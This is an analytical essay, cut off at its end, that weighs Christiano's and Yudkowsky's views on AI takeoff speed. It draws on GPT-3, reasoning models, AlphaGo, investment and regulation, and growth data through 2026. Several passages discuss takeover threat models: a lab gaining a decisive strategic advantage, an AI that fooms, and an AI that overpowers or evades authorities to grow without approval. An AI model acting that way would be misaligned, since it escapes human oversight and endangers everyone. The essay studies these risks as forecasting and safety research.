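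Gwern, a writer who had argued that larger models would keep gaining abilities, replied that people were excited about GPT-3 because of what it could do, not because of its score on that test, and that the graph had predicted none of those abilities. The scores didn't indicate that a model would be useful at 0.80, largely useless at 0.90 and laughable at 0.95. Gwern also objected that the trend itself needs explaining. "Progress is made out of stacked sigmoids", Gwern wrote, meaning that each method improves along an S-shaped curve and levels off, so the trend lasts only if someone finds the next method in time.

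Gwern then imagined asking a forecaster when a model would hack computers and escape onto the internet, which abilities would appear next, and how much money a further improvement would be worth. The forecaster could only answer that the line would stay straight.

Barnett replied that prediction error does track some things people care about. In a Google study of chatbots, people's ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were rose almost linearly as error fell. Barnett would be surprised if many abilities behaved very differently, and invited the other side to name one and bet on it. Gwern asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted what GPT-3 could do at its size. Barnett could not name anyone, but thought this question was much more specific than whether a model would reach GPT-3's score.

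Another commenter, Edouard Harris, explained how both could be right. An ability may improve smoothly along an S-shaped curve, but developers increase the size of their models in large steps, and a single step can carry them halfway up the curve. Harris gave arithmetic as an example. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the full model, the next size up, solved 80%. If OpenAI had trained several models of intermediate size, the change would probably have looked more gradual.

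Barnett had the better argument about when a model as good as GPT-3 would arrive, and Gwern had the better argument about whether anyone knew what it would be able to do. Gwern's point is more important for safety, because a developer needs to know before training the next model which dangerous abilities it will have. But it doesn't show that AI will transform the economy suddenly, because an ability can surprise everyone and still be worth little at first.

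In the conversation of 21 September, Christiano and colleagues discussed what GPT-3 was good for. Yudkowsky said it had very few applications and compared it to a driverless car that is almost worthless because it can handle only 99% of situations. Christiano thought the larger problem was that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". They disagreed about what it meant for the future, but neither thought it had gone from nothing to great economic value in one step.

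Yudkowsky still thought Gwern's questions illustrated well why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which someone points to a smooth line of prediction error and then expects abilities to be smooth too. Christiano rejected this and said he was happy to predict revenue, jobs and performance on any benchmark people already used.

### Models trained to reason

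The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It would become easier to make them write text that looked like abstract reasoning, but they would stay weak at reasoning compared with their other abilities, "and little will come of it".

Reasoning is one of the areas where language models improved most, but not only because they became larger. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% at the first attempt.

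In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar result in enough detail for others to copy. It applied reinforcement learning to a language model that had finished its ordinary training, and the model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

This was a jump from one generation of models to the next, at least in mathematics, but progress within each project was gradual. OpenAI reported that o1's score rose steadily with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek's model improved over thousands of training steps. One earlier step in the same direction came in 2022, when Google researchers showed a large model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57% without further training.

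Yang Yue and colleagues reported another sign of continuity in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with hundreds of tries the original models solved at least as many problems. The training seems to have made these models do reliably what they could already do occasionally. The result may not hold for the largest models, which had much more of this training.

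A broader measure shows progress speeding up, but no sudden leap. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in 2024 and early 2025, when reasoning models were arriving. The tasks were mostly in software, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

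In 2021, when he and Christiano discussed programs that prove theorems, Yudkowsky guessed that the field still needed a key trick as well as more investment, and that the trick might already be in one of the thousand papers he hadn't read. Reinforcement learning and most of the other ingredients of a reasoning model were already decades old. As with AlphaFold 2, much of the gain from reasoning models came from making known pieces work together.

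### What would count as a decisive insight

Most AI researchers would agree that the transformer was a great insight, so an insight's importance alone can't settle this dispute. To cause a fast takeoff, an insight would have to improve AI across many fields and take it from modest usefulness to overwhelming power before weaker versions had time to transform the economy. Developers would also have to be unable to get the same gains by spending a few times as much on the old methods.

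| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Very large gain within two years | Useful for one kind of problem, and a rival came close within months |
| Transformers | Useful across many fields, with an advantage that grows with scale | The gain took years to arrive |
| GPT-3 | Several abilities nobody had forecast | Nearly the same design as GPT-2, with few uses at first |
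| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | Fast gains in mathematics and programming | Built from older ideas, and others copied it within months |

No decisive insight in this sense had appeared by December 2026. The leading models are still language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning, and others have so far had time to adopt each new idea. This favours Christiano, but two ideas did change the rate of progress for the whole field, which is more such ideas than his remark about fewer big surprises would suggest.

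It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it may seem, because he expected the core of generality to appear only shortly before the end. When Christiano complained that this left nothing to test in advance, Yudkowsky replied that in some sad scenarios Christiano might be able to declare him right six months beforehand. He did accept one weaker test, saying he would be mildly surprised if AI was "a pretty big deal" ten years later, in 2031, and there was still no AGI.

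## Whether competition would leave a large lead open

Other developers have had time to adopt each new idea in AI because several well-funded companies were working on much the same thing. Christiano expected this to remain true up to the most powerful systems. "Takeoff speeds" considers the argument for fast takeoff that AGI will arrive as a side-effect of other work, so nobody will have raced to build the weaker versions. Christiano replied that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily.

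Yudkowsky was indifferent to this section. He had never expected AGI to be a side-effect, because he thought it was easier to build one on purpose than by accident. He did expect it to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. He wrote that its builders would be looking for commercial uses and would think they had found obvious ones at about the time "when all hell starts to break loose". Both men expected a deliberate project, but they disagreed about how close its rivals would be.

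### Half the money, six months earlier

Training a large AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer who has just finished training can use the same machines to run a huge number of copies, so the world might go from no such AI to millions almost immediately. The essay discusses this under the heading "Train vs. test".

Christiano argued that someone else would have an incentive to build a less capable system first. If a sum X is enough to build an AGI capable of world conquest, he thought it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone else to spend X/2 six months earlier on a system that could transform the world but not conquer it, because the profits in those six months would be absurdly large. He also argued that a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, then used it to take the leader's property.

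The argument is weakest when AI is improving fastest, because an earlier investor gets less for their money when training costs are falling quickly. If the cost of training a given system halves every year, X/2 spent six months ago bought about 35% as much effective training as X buys now. If spending halves with each further six months back, the X/16 spent two years ago bought 1/64 as much. If costs fall tenfold every year, these figures drop to 16% and 1/1,600.

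Yudkowsky agreed that a more primitive version of a world-conquering technology should make money if nothing in the technology, its abilities or its surroundings changes abruptly. He imagined a company selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end of the world. But he feared an AI that had foomed and developed nanotechnology, and he wrote that the AI of six months earlier "did not do 95% of a foom".

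He also thought Christiano was assuming that developers had solved alignment. The X/2 investor can collect those profits, or win a war, only if a system that is almost capable of taking over the world does what its owner wants. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would already be dangerous enough to foom if its developers failed to align it. In his view, sensible developers would hold it back until they could use it to stop anyone else from ending the world. If they took much longer than six months, somebody less careful would build an AI that foomed.

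This is a good objection to the military half of Christiano's argument, since a general can't safely rely on a weapon with aims of its own. It is weaker against the commercial half. Companies have sold language models to hundreds of millions of people without being able to make them reliably behave as intended, and customers pay because the models are useful most of the time. Competition could lead companies to sell dangerous systems early, which would spread the technology but make the world less safe.

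### Secrets that nobody else is funding

In his longer comment the day after the chat, Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, which is something people could find out but few yet know. Thiel thinks people have to believe such secrets exist to be motivated to innovate, and that innovation has declined partly because they stopped believing this.

Yudkowsky called the essay's picture of AGI "perfectly anti-Thielian". As he understood it, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path to AGI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. For that to be true, many powerful organisations would already have to know which path led to AGI and how profitable it would be, and be investing in it. He said that Earth does not work this way, unlike a world in his fiction where companies build vaccine factories before a pandemic because someone has calculated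 that they will be profitable.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that AGI must depend on a secret. He could imagine it coming from further work on an approach that had already made people rich and attracted dozens of competitors, but he objected to assuming this by default. He argued that even in a mature industry, one company can have an advantage that its competitors lack. His example was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced computer chips. Intel had been ahead before it. His example in AI was DeepMind. In the chat, he had also asked how Nvidia kept such a large profit margin on its chips.

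TSMC is a strong example for Yudkowsky because it led even though competitors were investing billions in chipmaking and progress was steady. But its lead hasn't let it overpower anyone. Christiano replied in the chat that nobody cared very much about getting ahead of TSMC, because the payoff was tiny compared with the sums he expected in AI.

Christiano gave a fuller answer on 23 September, in a discussion he published with Ngo and colleagues. He hadn't read Thiel, but he had two reasons to doubt that a small group would find something enormous. Making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong regularity. More people also work on a technology when the returns are bigger, though he thought this was slightly less reliable.

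Bensinger suggested that the Wright brothers illustrated the difference between the two views. In his account, Yudkowsky would say they knew a secret, while Christiano would say nearly everyone knew where to look but also knew the invention wouldn't make them rich, so few people tried. Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood Christiano, there could be a secret only because the industry was tiny and the invention was almost worthless at first.

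Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano also needed to show that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, that several groups would spend $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion would already buy great benefits. He said that an invention sometimes takes 20 people or 200, and that core research teams often don't work well above about 50.

Yudkowsky also doubted that investors see far enough ahead. In September 2021 markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, and he had been reading about it for weeks. If traders could be so late, he asked, why would companies invest in AI early enough to smooth out its effects? Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the wider swings around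 Evergrande itself. But late investors are a problem for Christiano's argument only if they are later than the lone project. Investors can also misjudge an industry for years while several companies in it make steady progress.

Bensinger made the more basic objection that even a perfectly efficient market doesn't reflect undiscovered facts about nature. He argued that if physics had allowed one doctoral student to work out a nuclear bomb in private, as Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, the bomb would have been invented that way.

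Shah replied that if new discoveries rarely have an immediate effect in other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. He would start with about a 5% chance that AI was an exception and revise that estimate as he learned more. He compared this to doubting that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home, which is sensible until you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. He knew of no comparable fact about AI. Bensinger thought the example of humans was one, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once.

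The forum post *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that people who expect AI to improve smoothly must explain what would slow it down after it has begun to do impressive things, and keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Its author couldn't see what would do this. A shortage of computing power might, since a data centre takes years to build, but it would slow a sudden breakthrough only if the breakthrough needed more computing power than its discoverers already had.

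Yudkowsky gave one more reason to expect leaders without close rivals. He said Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, despite having billions of dollars to offer. If the best people have so few near equals, he expected the best AI projects to have even fewer. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was recalling a conversation. Christiano said he expected technology to progress as it had in the past, and that this implied nothing about how much people differ. The comparison with Jobs is also weak because a rival can hire a laboratory's researchers and read its papers, whereas nobody could copy Jobs's judgement.

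### What happened in Go

The two men argued longest over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, the following March. Yudkowsky saw it as a clear break in the trend. He wrote that AlphaGo contained only a small amount of new technology, yet nobody could have drawn a smooth line from earlier programs' Go ability to AlphaGo's. Alexander agreed in Astral Codex Ten that it was a discontinuous improvement.

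In conversations he and colleagues published, Christiano tried to measure how far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend in Go programs. Go players measure a difference in strength in stones, the head start the weaker player needs to make the game even. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was barely ahead of the trend.

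But the program kept improving quickly. Christiano compared the strongest version DeepMind described in 2017 with the best program of 2012. The 2017 version was about 3,200 Elo points stronger. Progress had previously been about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made sixteen years of progress in five and was eleven years ahead. Christiano subtracted some years because hardware had become faster and because a program's games against itself exaggerate its gains. He first put the lead at about five years, then at seven to nine, and finally at ten.

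Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched for a measure that made the past look predictable. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional at Go in four years was an enormous leap, and he didn't remember AI researchers saying a year beforehand that they were about to beat the professionals. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

Christiano was right about the first version, but his final figure of ten years supports Yudkowsky more than Christiano seemed to expect. AI Impacts called jumps of about that size rare, and here one laboratory got ten years ahead of the old trend in a field where people had been writing programs for almost half a century.

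Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the best earlier programs, before DeepMind brought in a large team and Google's computers. A field can go from small to large investment only once. He said a newcomer in later AI would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, though he thought much less than that would be enough to prevent another jump like AlphaGo's.

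Yudkowsky wasn't sure that total spending on a field was the right measure. He said companies had been investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of fifteen people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a similar system. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the system that ended the world came from "a weird prototype off to one side".

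Christiano's explanation fits what happened next. DeepMind published its methods, and in 2018 Facebook released a similar program that also beat leading professionals. Other companies could close the gap once they knew what to build and had a reason to pay for it. But they learned what to build from DeepMind, and a laboratory that expected its discovery to give it power over its rivals might not publish it.

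The most extreme case Christiano found plausible was something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, with someone spending $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from the country with about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, although the project itself took only a couple of per cent of that total. This link between spending and success makes a small unknown group less likely to win, but it doesn't make a large lead less likely, because the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years.

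### Several secrets of medium size

A commenter on the transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano published thought Yudkowsky was treating the question as all or nothing, rather than as a matter of how uneven progress is. The commenter wrote that slow takeoff rules out one big secret that leads to both 30% growth and Dyson spheres, but is compatible with "a bunch of medium-sized $1B secrets" that different companies discover and that together speed up growth.

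Suppose AI has to become about a thousand times as useful before it transforms the world. If that takes ten secrets, each of which doubles its usefulness, a company that keeps one to itself has AI twice as useful as its rivals', and a company that keeps three has AI eight times as useful. If it takes two secrets, each worth a factor of 32, a company that keeps one is 32 times ahead, which is too far for its rivals to catch up. The history of transformers and reasoning models looks more like the first case, except that the transformer was worth much more than one doubling.

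The commenter's version is easier to defend than the world without secrets that Yudkowsky described, and Christiano's two beliefs require nothing stronger. The commenter's version is also compatible with a company collecting several secrets.

### What companies have spent

In the chat, Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware R&D and $10 billion on AI R&D. He bet that spending would be "something more like trillions" by the time of takeoff, driven mostly by the hope of future profit, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected investment to rise quickly only if AI could make huge profits without regulators stopping it.

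Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, based on Fortune's figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). By late October, those four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

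These totals aren't directly comparable with Christiano's because most of the money goes to data centres and equipment, which he would not have counted as research. Some is unrelated to AI, and the commitments include leases of up to thirty years. But investment has come much closer to what he described than to what Yudkowsky expected. Revenue is far behind investment. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Investors have been paying for profits they hope to see later, as Christiano predicted.

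He had also said that a jump from $100 billion of research in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. The increase planned for 2026 is steep, at up to 80%, but far smaller than that.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading laboratories were close together at the end of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models roughly tied on its index of benchmarks. But when its staff graded the two models on tasks from their own work, OpenAI's scored 17 points lower. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the same famous conjecture in computer science, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

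Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the best closed ones. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the strongest open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A gap of months is much shorter than DeepMind's lead in Go. It also means a company that falls behind can download a nearly current model for free and start from there.

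These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have announced mathematical results from internal models, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead either company is in private.

Competitors' spending may also do less to prevent a large lead than Christiano hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in AI abilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which was typically less than outsiders had guessed. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Many companies could afford that, but few can train such a model, partly because the leaders have not published everything they know and partly because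 the experiments that come first cost much more. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Months that count for decades

A crowded field makes a large lead less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

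His argument starts with military history. Navies replaced their best ships so often that the leading fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead would be equivalent to a lead of between about four months and three years.

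People often object that to gain a large lead, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project chooses which of its innovations to publish. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most unpublished ones leads, even if it produces only a small share of all innovations.

The table applies his model to ten imaginary projects. The leader makes 12 innovations a year and the others make 10 each, with no duplicates. The last column shows how much longer a rival would need, after three years, to reach the point the leader has already reached.

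| Who publishes | Innovations the leader can use | Innovations a rival can use | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes half | 171 | 168 | 3 weeks |
| The leader publishes nothing, the others half | 171 | 150 | 5 months |
| Nobody publishes | 36 | 30 | 7 months |

The leader is only 20% faster than each rival in every row, but secrecy lengthens its lead from three weeks to several months. When nobody publishes, everyone also progresses much more slowly, so the leader does best if only it keeps its discoveries secret. Real projects duplicate one another's discoveries, so their lags would be shorter.

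Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research did, because people would still do most of the leaking and spying. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't think companies would have to sell their discoveries quickly, because DeepMind had gone years without a profit while its parent company funded it.

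He admitted that this was an argument by analogy and he was not very confident in it. In his example, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he began with, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the world would have to be moving 60 times as fast as it did then for six months to equal 30 years. Beating the world of 30 years ago is also easier than beating rivals who know they are behind and can ally against the leader. Kokotajlo thought such alliances would be hard to form in AI, where progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face.

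The 2026 lags between the leader and its competitors would be too short for a takeover if AI kept improving at its present speed. The same lags would be more dangerous if AI began to do most of the research, because a leader with a few months' head start could then pull further ahead before anyone caught up.

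## Whether weaker AI would speed up the economy first

One of the nine arguments for fast takeoff starts from deployment lag, the delay between a technology working and people using it widely. The leading companies' AI models are only months apart, but most businesses take much longer than that to put a new one to full use, because they have to choose a product, retrain their staff and change how they work. A very powerful AI could do all of this for them, so it might spread almost at once and transform the economy before its weaker predecessors were widely used.

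Christiano answered that some AI in between would take "an intermediate length of time to deploy". This is very likely true, but it isn't enough to support his forecast, because the order in which AI systems affect the economy depends on how quickly the deployment delay shrinks. The table shows two imaginary cases, each with three systems built two years apart.

| System built in | Delay, if it shrinks slowly | In wide use by | Delay, if it shrinks quickly | In wide use by |
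|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8 years | 2038 | 8 years | 2038 |
| 2032 | 7 years | 2039 | 5 years | 2037 |
| 2034 | 6 years | 2040 | 2 years | 2036 |

In both cases, the 2032 system's delay falls between those of the other two. If the delay shrinks slowly, the systems reach the economy in the order they were built, but if it shrinks quickly, the strongest system gets there first and nobody has much reason to finish adopting the other two. Christiano's argument therefore requires the delay to fall by less than a year for each year of progress.

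The speed of AI's economic effects also depends on whether customers can add better AI to what they already use. In a published chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the company that ended the world would be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that regulators would normally have approved it a few years after the world had ended. Christiano thought self-driving cars would probably be common by then, so the question was whether their makers could add the improvements to cars already on the road. A firm that already uses a language model can switch to a better one in an afternoon, but it will take longer to find work for the new model that the old one couldn't do.

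### Removing the last person

Another argument for fast takeoff is that output could jump once AI can do every part of a job. If AI does its part of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the usual speed, output doubles when AI does half the work, rises tenfold when it does 90%, and rises a hundredfold when it does 99%. The person's work still limits output at that point, so automating the last 1% could bring another enormous increase.

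Christiano answered that just before people leave a process entirely, they will be "modestly improving output" rather than holding it back. An AI that can do 99 steps of a job can probably do the hundredth badly. Its owner will keep a person on that step only while the better result is worth the wait, and the person's work will add less as the AI improves. Even if Christiano is wrong about this, his view has some support, because a process that has become a hundred times as productive has already changed a great deal before the last person leaves.

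Yudkowsky thought the section had little to do with his own view, and called it a poor description of how horses were phased out of automobiles or humans out of Go. His examples work for a single machine or game. No carmaker ever used horses to improve its engines slightly. But in transport as a whole, horses and engines worked side by side for decades, with trains carrying goods between towns and horses taking them to the door.

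Both the argument and the answer depend on the owner being free to remove the person. Where the law requires a doctor's signature or an inspector's visit, the owner has to keep the person, no matter how little they add.

### Rules as the limit on growth

Yudkowsky attributed much of the lag in deployment to slow adoption, regulation and bureaucracy. In his view, people already know how to make the world much richer but don't allow it. "If doubling GDP is such a big deal, go open borders and build houses," he wrote. He expected it to be illegal for AIs to build houses because it was already illegal for people.

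Yudkowsky's main example was vaccines. He said scientists could already design one in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would make almost no difference. Moderna, for example, settled on a design for its Covid vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time.

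Regulation caused only part of the delay. Moderna also had to build up production, and its main trial had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease. Delays like these would slow even an AI that ignored every law, unless it could find out what it needed without a trial. The authorities moved far faster than usual because the disease was doing so much damage, which suggests that regulators can relax rules when enough is at stake.

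Open borders are a stronger example. Some economists have estimated that letting people work in any country would roughly double world output, but no rich country has come close to trying it. Yudkowsky added that AI might translate flawlessly years before AGI without removing the barriers to trade and migration, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

Yudkowsky thought regulation created a threshold, where a little cleverness had no economic benefit unless it was enough to get round the rules. He compared Bitcoin with e-gold, an earlier digital currency that the American authorities had prosecuted. A version of e-gold that was 10% better would still have been illegal, so someone had to invent a currency that no government could easily close down. This gave him another reason to expect output to stay on trend until an AI could overpower or evade the authorities and carry on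 "without FDA approval".

If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano can't use the absence of sudden fortunes as evidence against a sudden takeoff. Christiano recognised this near the end of the chat, when he said his main change of mind that night was realising that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable AI, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Regulation would prevent the profitable AI but not the world-ending one. This makes Yudkowsky's position consistent, but it removes one of the few ways to test it in advance.

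### Factories, solar panels and robots

Yudkowsky asked what a general AI revolution would build. He argued that rules accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and that building houses was illegal anyway. Christiano answered "factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines". He added computers and the many other things that go into a data centre, and said that "factories" covered a thousand different products. He accepted that some governments might block the construction, but thought it unlikely that all would.

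Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that governments make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision", as if they had coordinated. This is true of migration policy in most rich countries, although foreigners make up around nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, usually without any prospect of citizenship. Governments differ more on industry. China installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2024, while developers in other countries waited years for permits and grid connections.

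A single willing country could be enough if it was large. Suppose AI makes one country's output grow by 50% a year, the rate Christiano imagined for AI that was "merely very powerful", while output elsewhere grows by 3%. The table shows what happens to world output for different starting sizes of that country.

| Country's share of world output at the start | World growth in the first year | World output after four years (start = 100) |
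|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 132 |
| 10% | 8% | 152 |
| 25% | 15% | 211 |

A country with a quarter of world output, about the share of the United States, could pass Christiano's test by growing 50% a year, which would double the world economy in four years even if no other country grew, but a small country with permissive laws could not. Growth that fast would be hard for any country, since it would still need imported materials and foreign customers, but Yudkowsky's argument requires every large economy to refuse to allow it.

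Countries also have a reason to permit factories that doesn't apply to migration. A country that refuses to build while its rival's industry grows by half each year will soon be much weaker. This pressure would be greatest in the industries that make weapons and computers. Housing could remain as restricted as ever, since an economy can grow enormously without many more homes.

Christiano thought AI could speed up the economy without spreading to every workplace. He said Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and similar companies would make up 10% to 20%. He thought steel production might stay flat or fall before takeoff, because manufacturers would be switching to computers. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the soaring prices of Tesla shares and Bitcoin had done little for steel or housing, which is consistent with Christiano's scenario.

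The regulation argument gives some support to the fast view even if Christiano is right about how AI improves. Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. The same could happen elsewhere in the economy. If governments kept capable AI out of most industries for ten years and then let it in, its effects would arrive far more suddenly than its abilities had.

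### Growth of 10% in one year

The two men came closest to agreeing on a test with Christiano's milder sign, world growth of 10% in a single year, though he worried that it might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky could imagine this growth happening if a laboratory got GPT-4 far ahead of any political opposition and used it to flood Twitter with persuasive support for building more houses. AI would then raise output by getting the rules changed rather than by producing anything itself.

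Yudkowsky remembered ordinary world economic growth as about 5% a year. Christiano found that it had mostly been 3% to 4% since 2010, and 5.5% in 2006–2007, so 10% would be far outside normal variation. Yudkowsky's exception for rebounds was sensible, since world output grew by more than 6% in 2021 after shrinking the year before.

If such growth came from AI, both men would see it as the start of what Christiano had forecast, in Yudkowsky's case partly because AGI would have taken so long to arrive. Yudkowsky thought such growth was also possible under his own view, because AI without much generality might be adopted in enough separate industries. They agreed to formalise the bet at some point, and Christiano recognised that they would also need a way to give Yudkowsky credit before the end of the world.

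### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Nothing like this had happened by December 2026. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). On 4 December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). AI would have to add about seven percentage points to world growth for it to reach Christiano's 10%.

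AI was already affecting these figures, mainly through companies' spending on it. AI investment was offsetting an energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel, according to Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The four largest American investors in AI planned to spend up to $330 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to about 0.3% of world output. CFi.CN's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026), a Chinese summary of the OECD's forecasts, reports that South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips, might grow by 3.8% in 2026, compared with 1% for the euro area.

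The boom began where Christiano expected, since chips and data centres were on his list. It is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had accepted in the chat that hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on AI could raise world output by a similar amount. Building a data centre counts towards output even if the AI inside it never does anything useful.

The gains from using AI were smaller and harder to see. The OECD estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of individuals used AI every day, and most firms that had adopted it had not reorganised their work around it. The OECD found no evidence that AI had reduced overall employment.

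Electricity spread in a similar way. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get their big productivity gains until the 1920s. Many owners had only replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. The delay came more from habit and the cost of rebuilding than from law, so the regulation Yudkowsky blames doesn't fully explain slow adoption.

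AI companies' revenue was still tiny compared with the world economy. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Adding Anthropic's $17 billion gives an annual rate of $108 billion, or about 0.09% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. The total leaves out what Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies earn from AI.

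Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI adds. Some of it is money that customers used to spend on other things. On the other hand, Yudkowsky pointed out that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value it produces, and that better technology may not do much to change this.

But a small share can grow quickly. The next table shows what happens if revenue starts at $108 billion in 2026 and doubles or triples every year. For simplicity, it holds the rest of the economy at $120 trillion and treats all new revenue as extra output.

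| Year | Share of world output, doubling | Points added to growth | Share of world output, tripling | Points added to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 2029 | 0.7% | 0.4 | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| 2030 | 1.4% | 0.7 | 7.3% | 4.9 |
| 2031 | 2.9% | 1.4 | 22% | 14.6 |

World growth, including ordinary growth of 3%, would pass 10% in 2031 if revenue tripled every year and in 2034 if it doubled. Even if revenue tripled, economists would have trouble finding AI's contribution in the world figures for 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in one quarter. At that pace it would grow fivefold in a year, though few companies keep up such growth once they are large.

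Christiano would therefore expect the 2026 figures several years before takeoff, and Yudkowsky would expect them at any time before the end. They would be strong evidence against Christiano's view only if the most powerful AI arrived very soon. If it arrived in 2028, even tripling revenue would leave weaker AI with less than 1% of world output.

### Losing control before output rises

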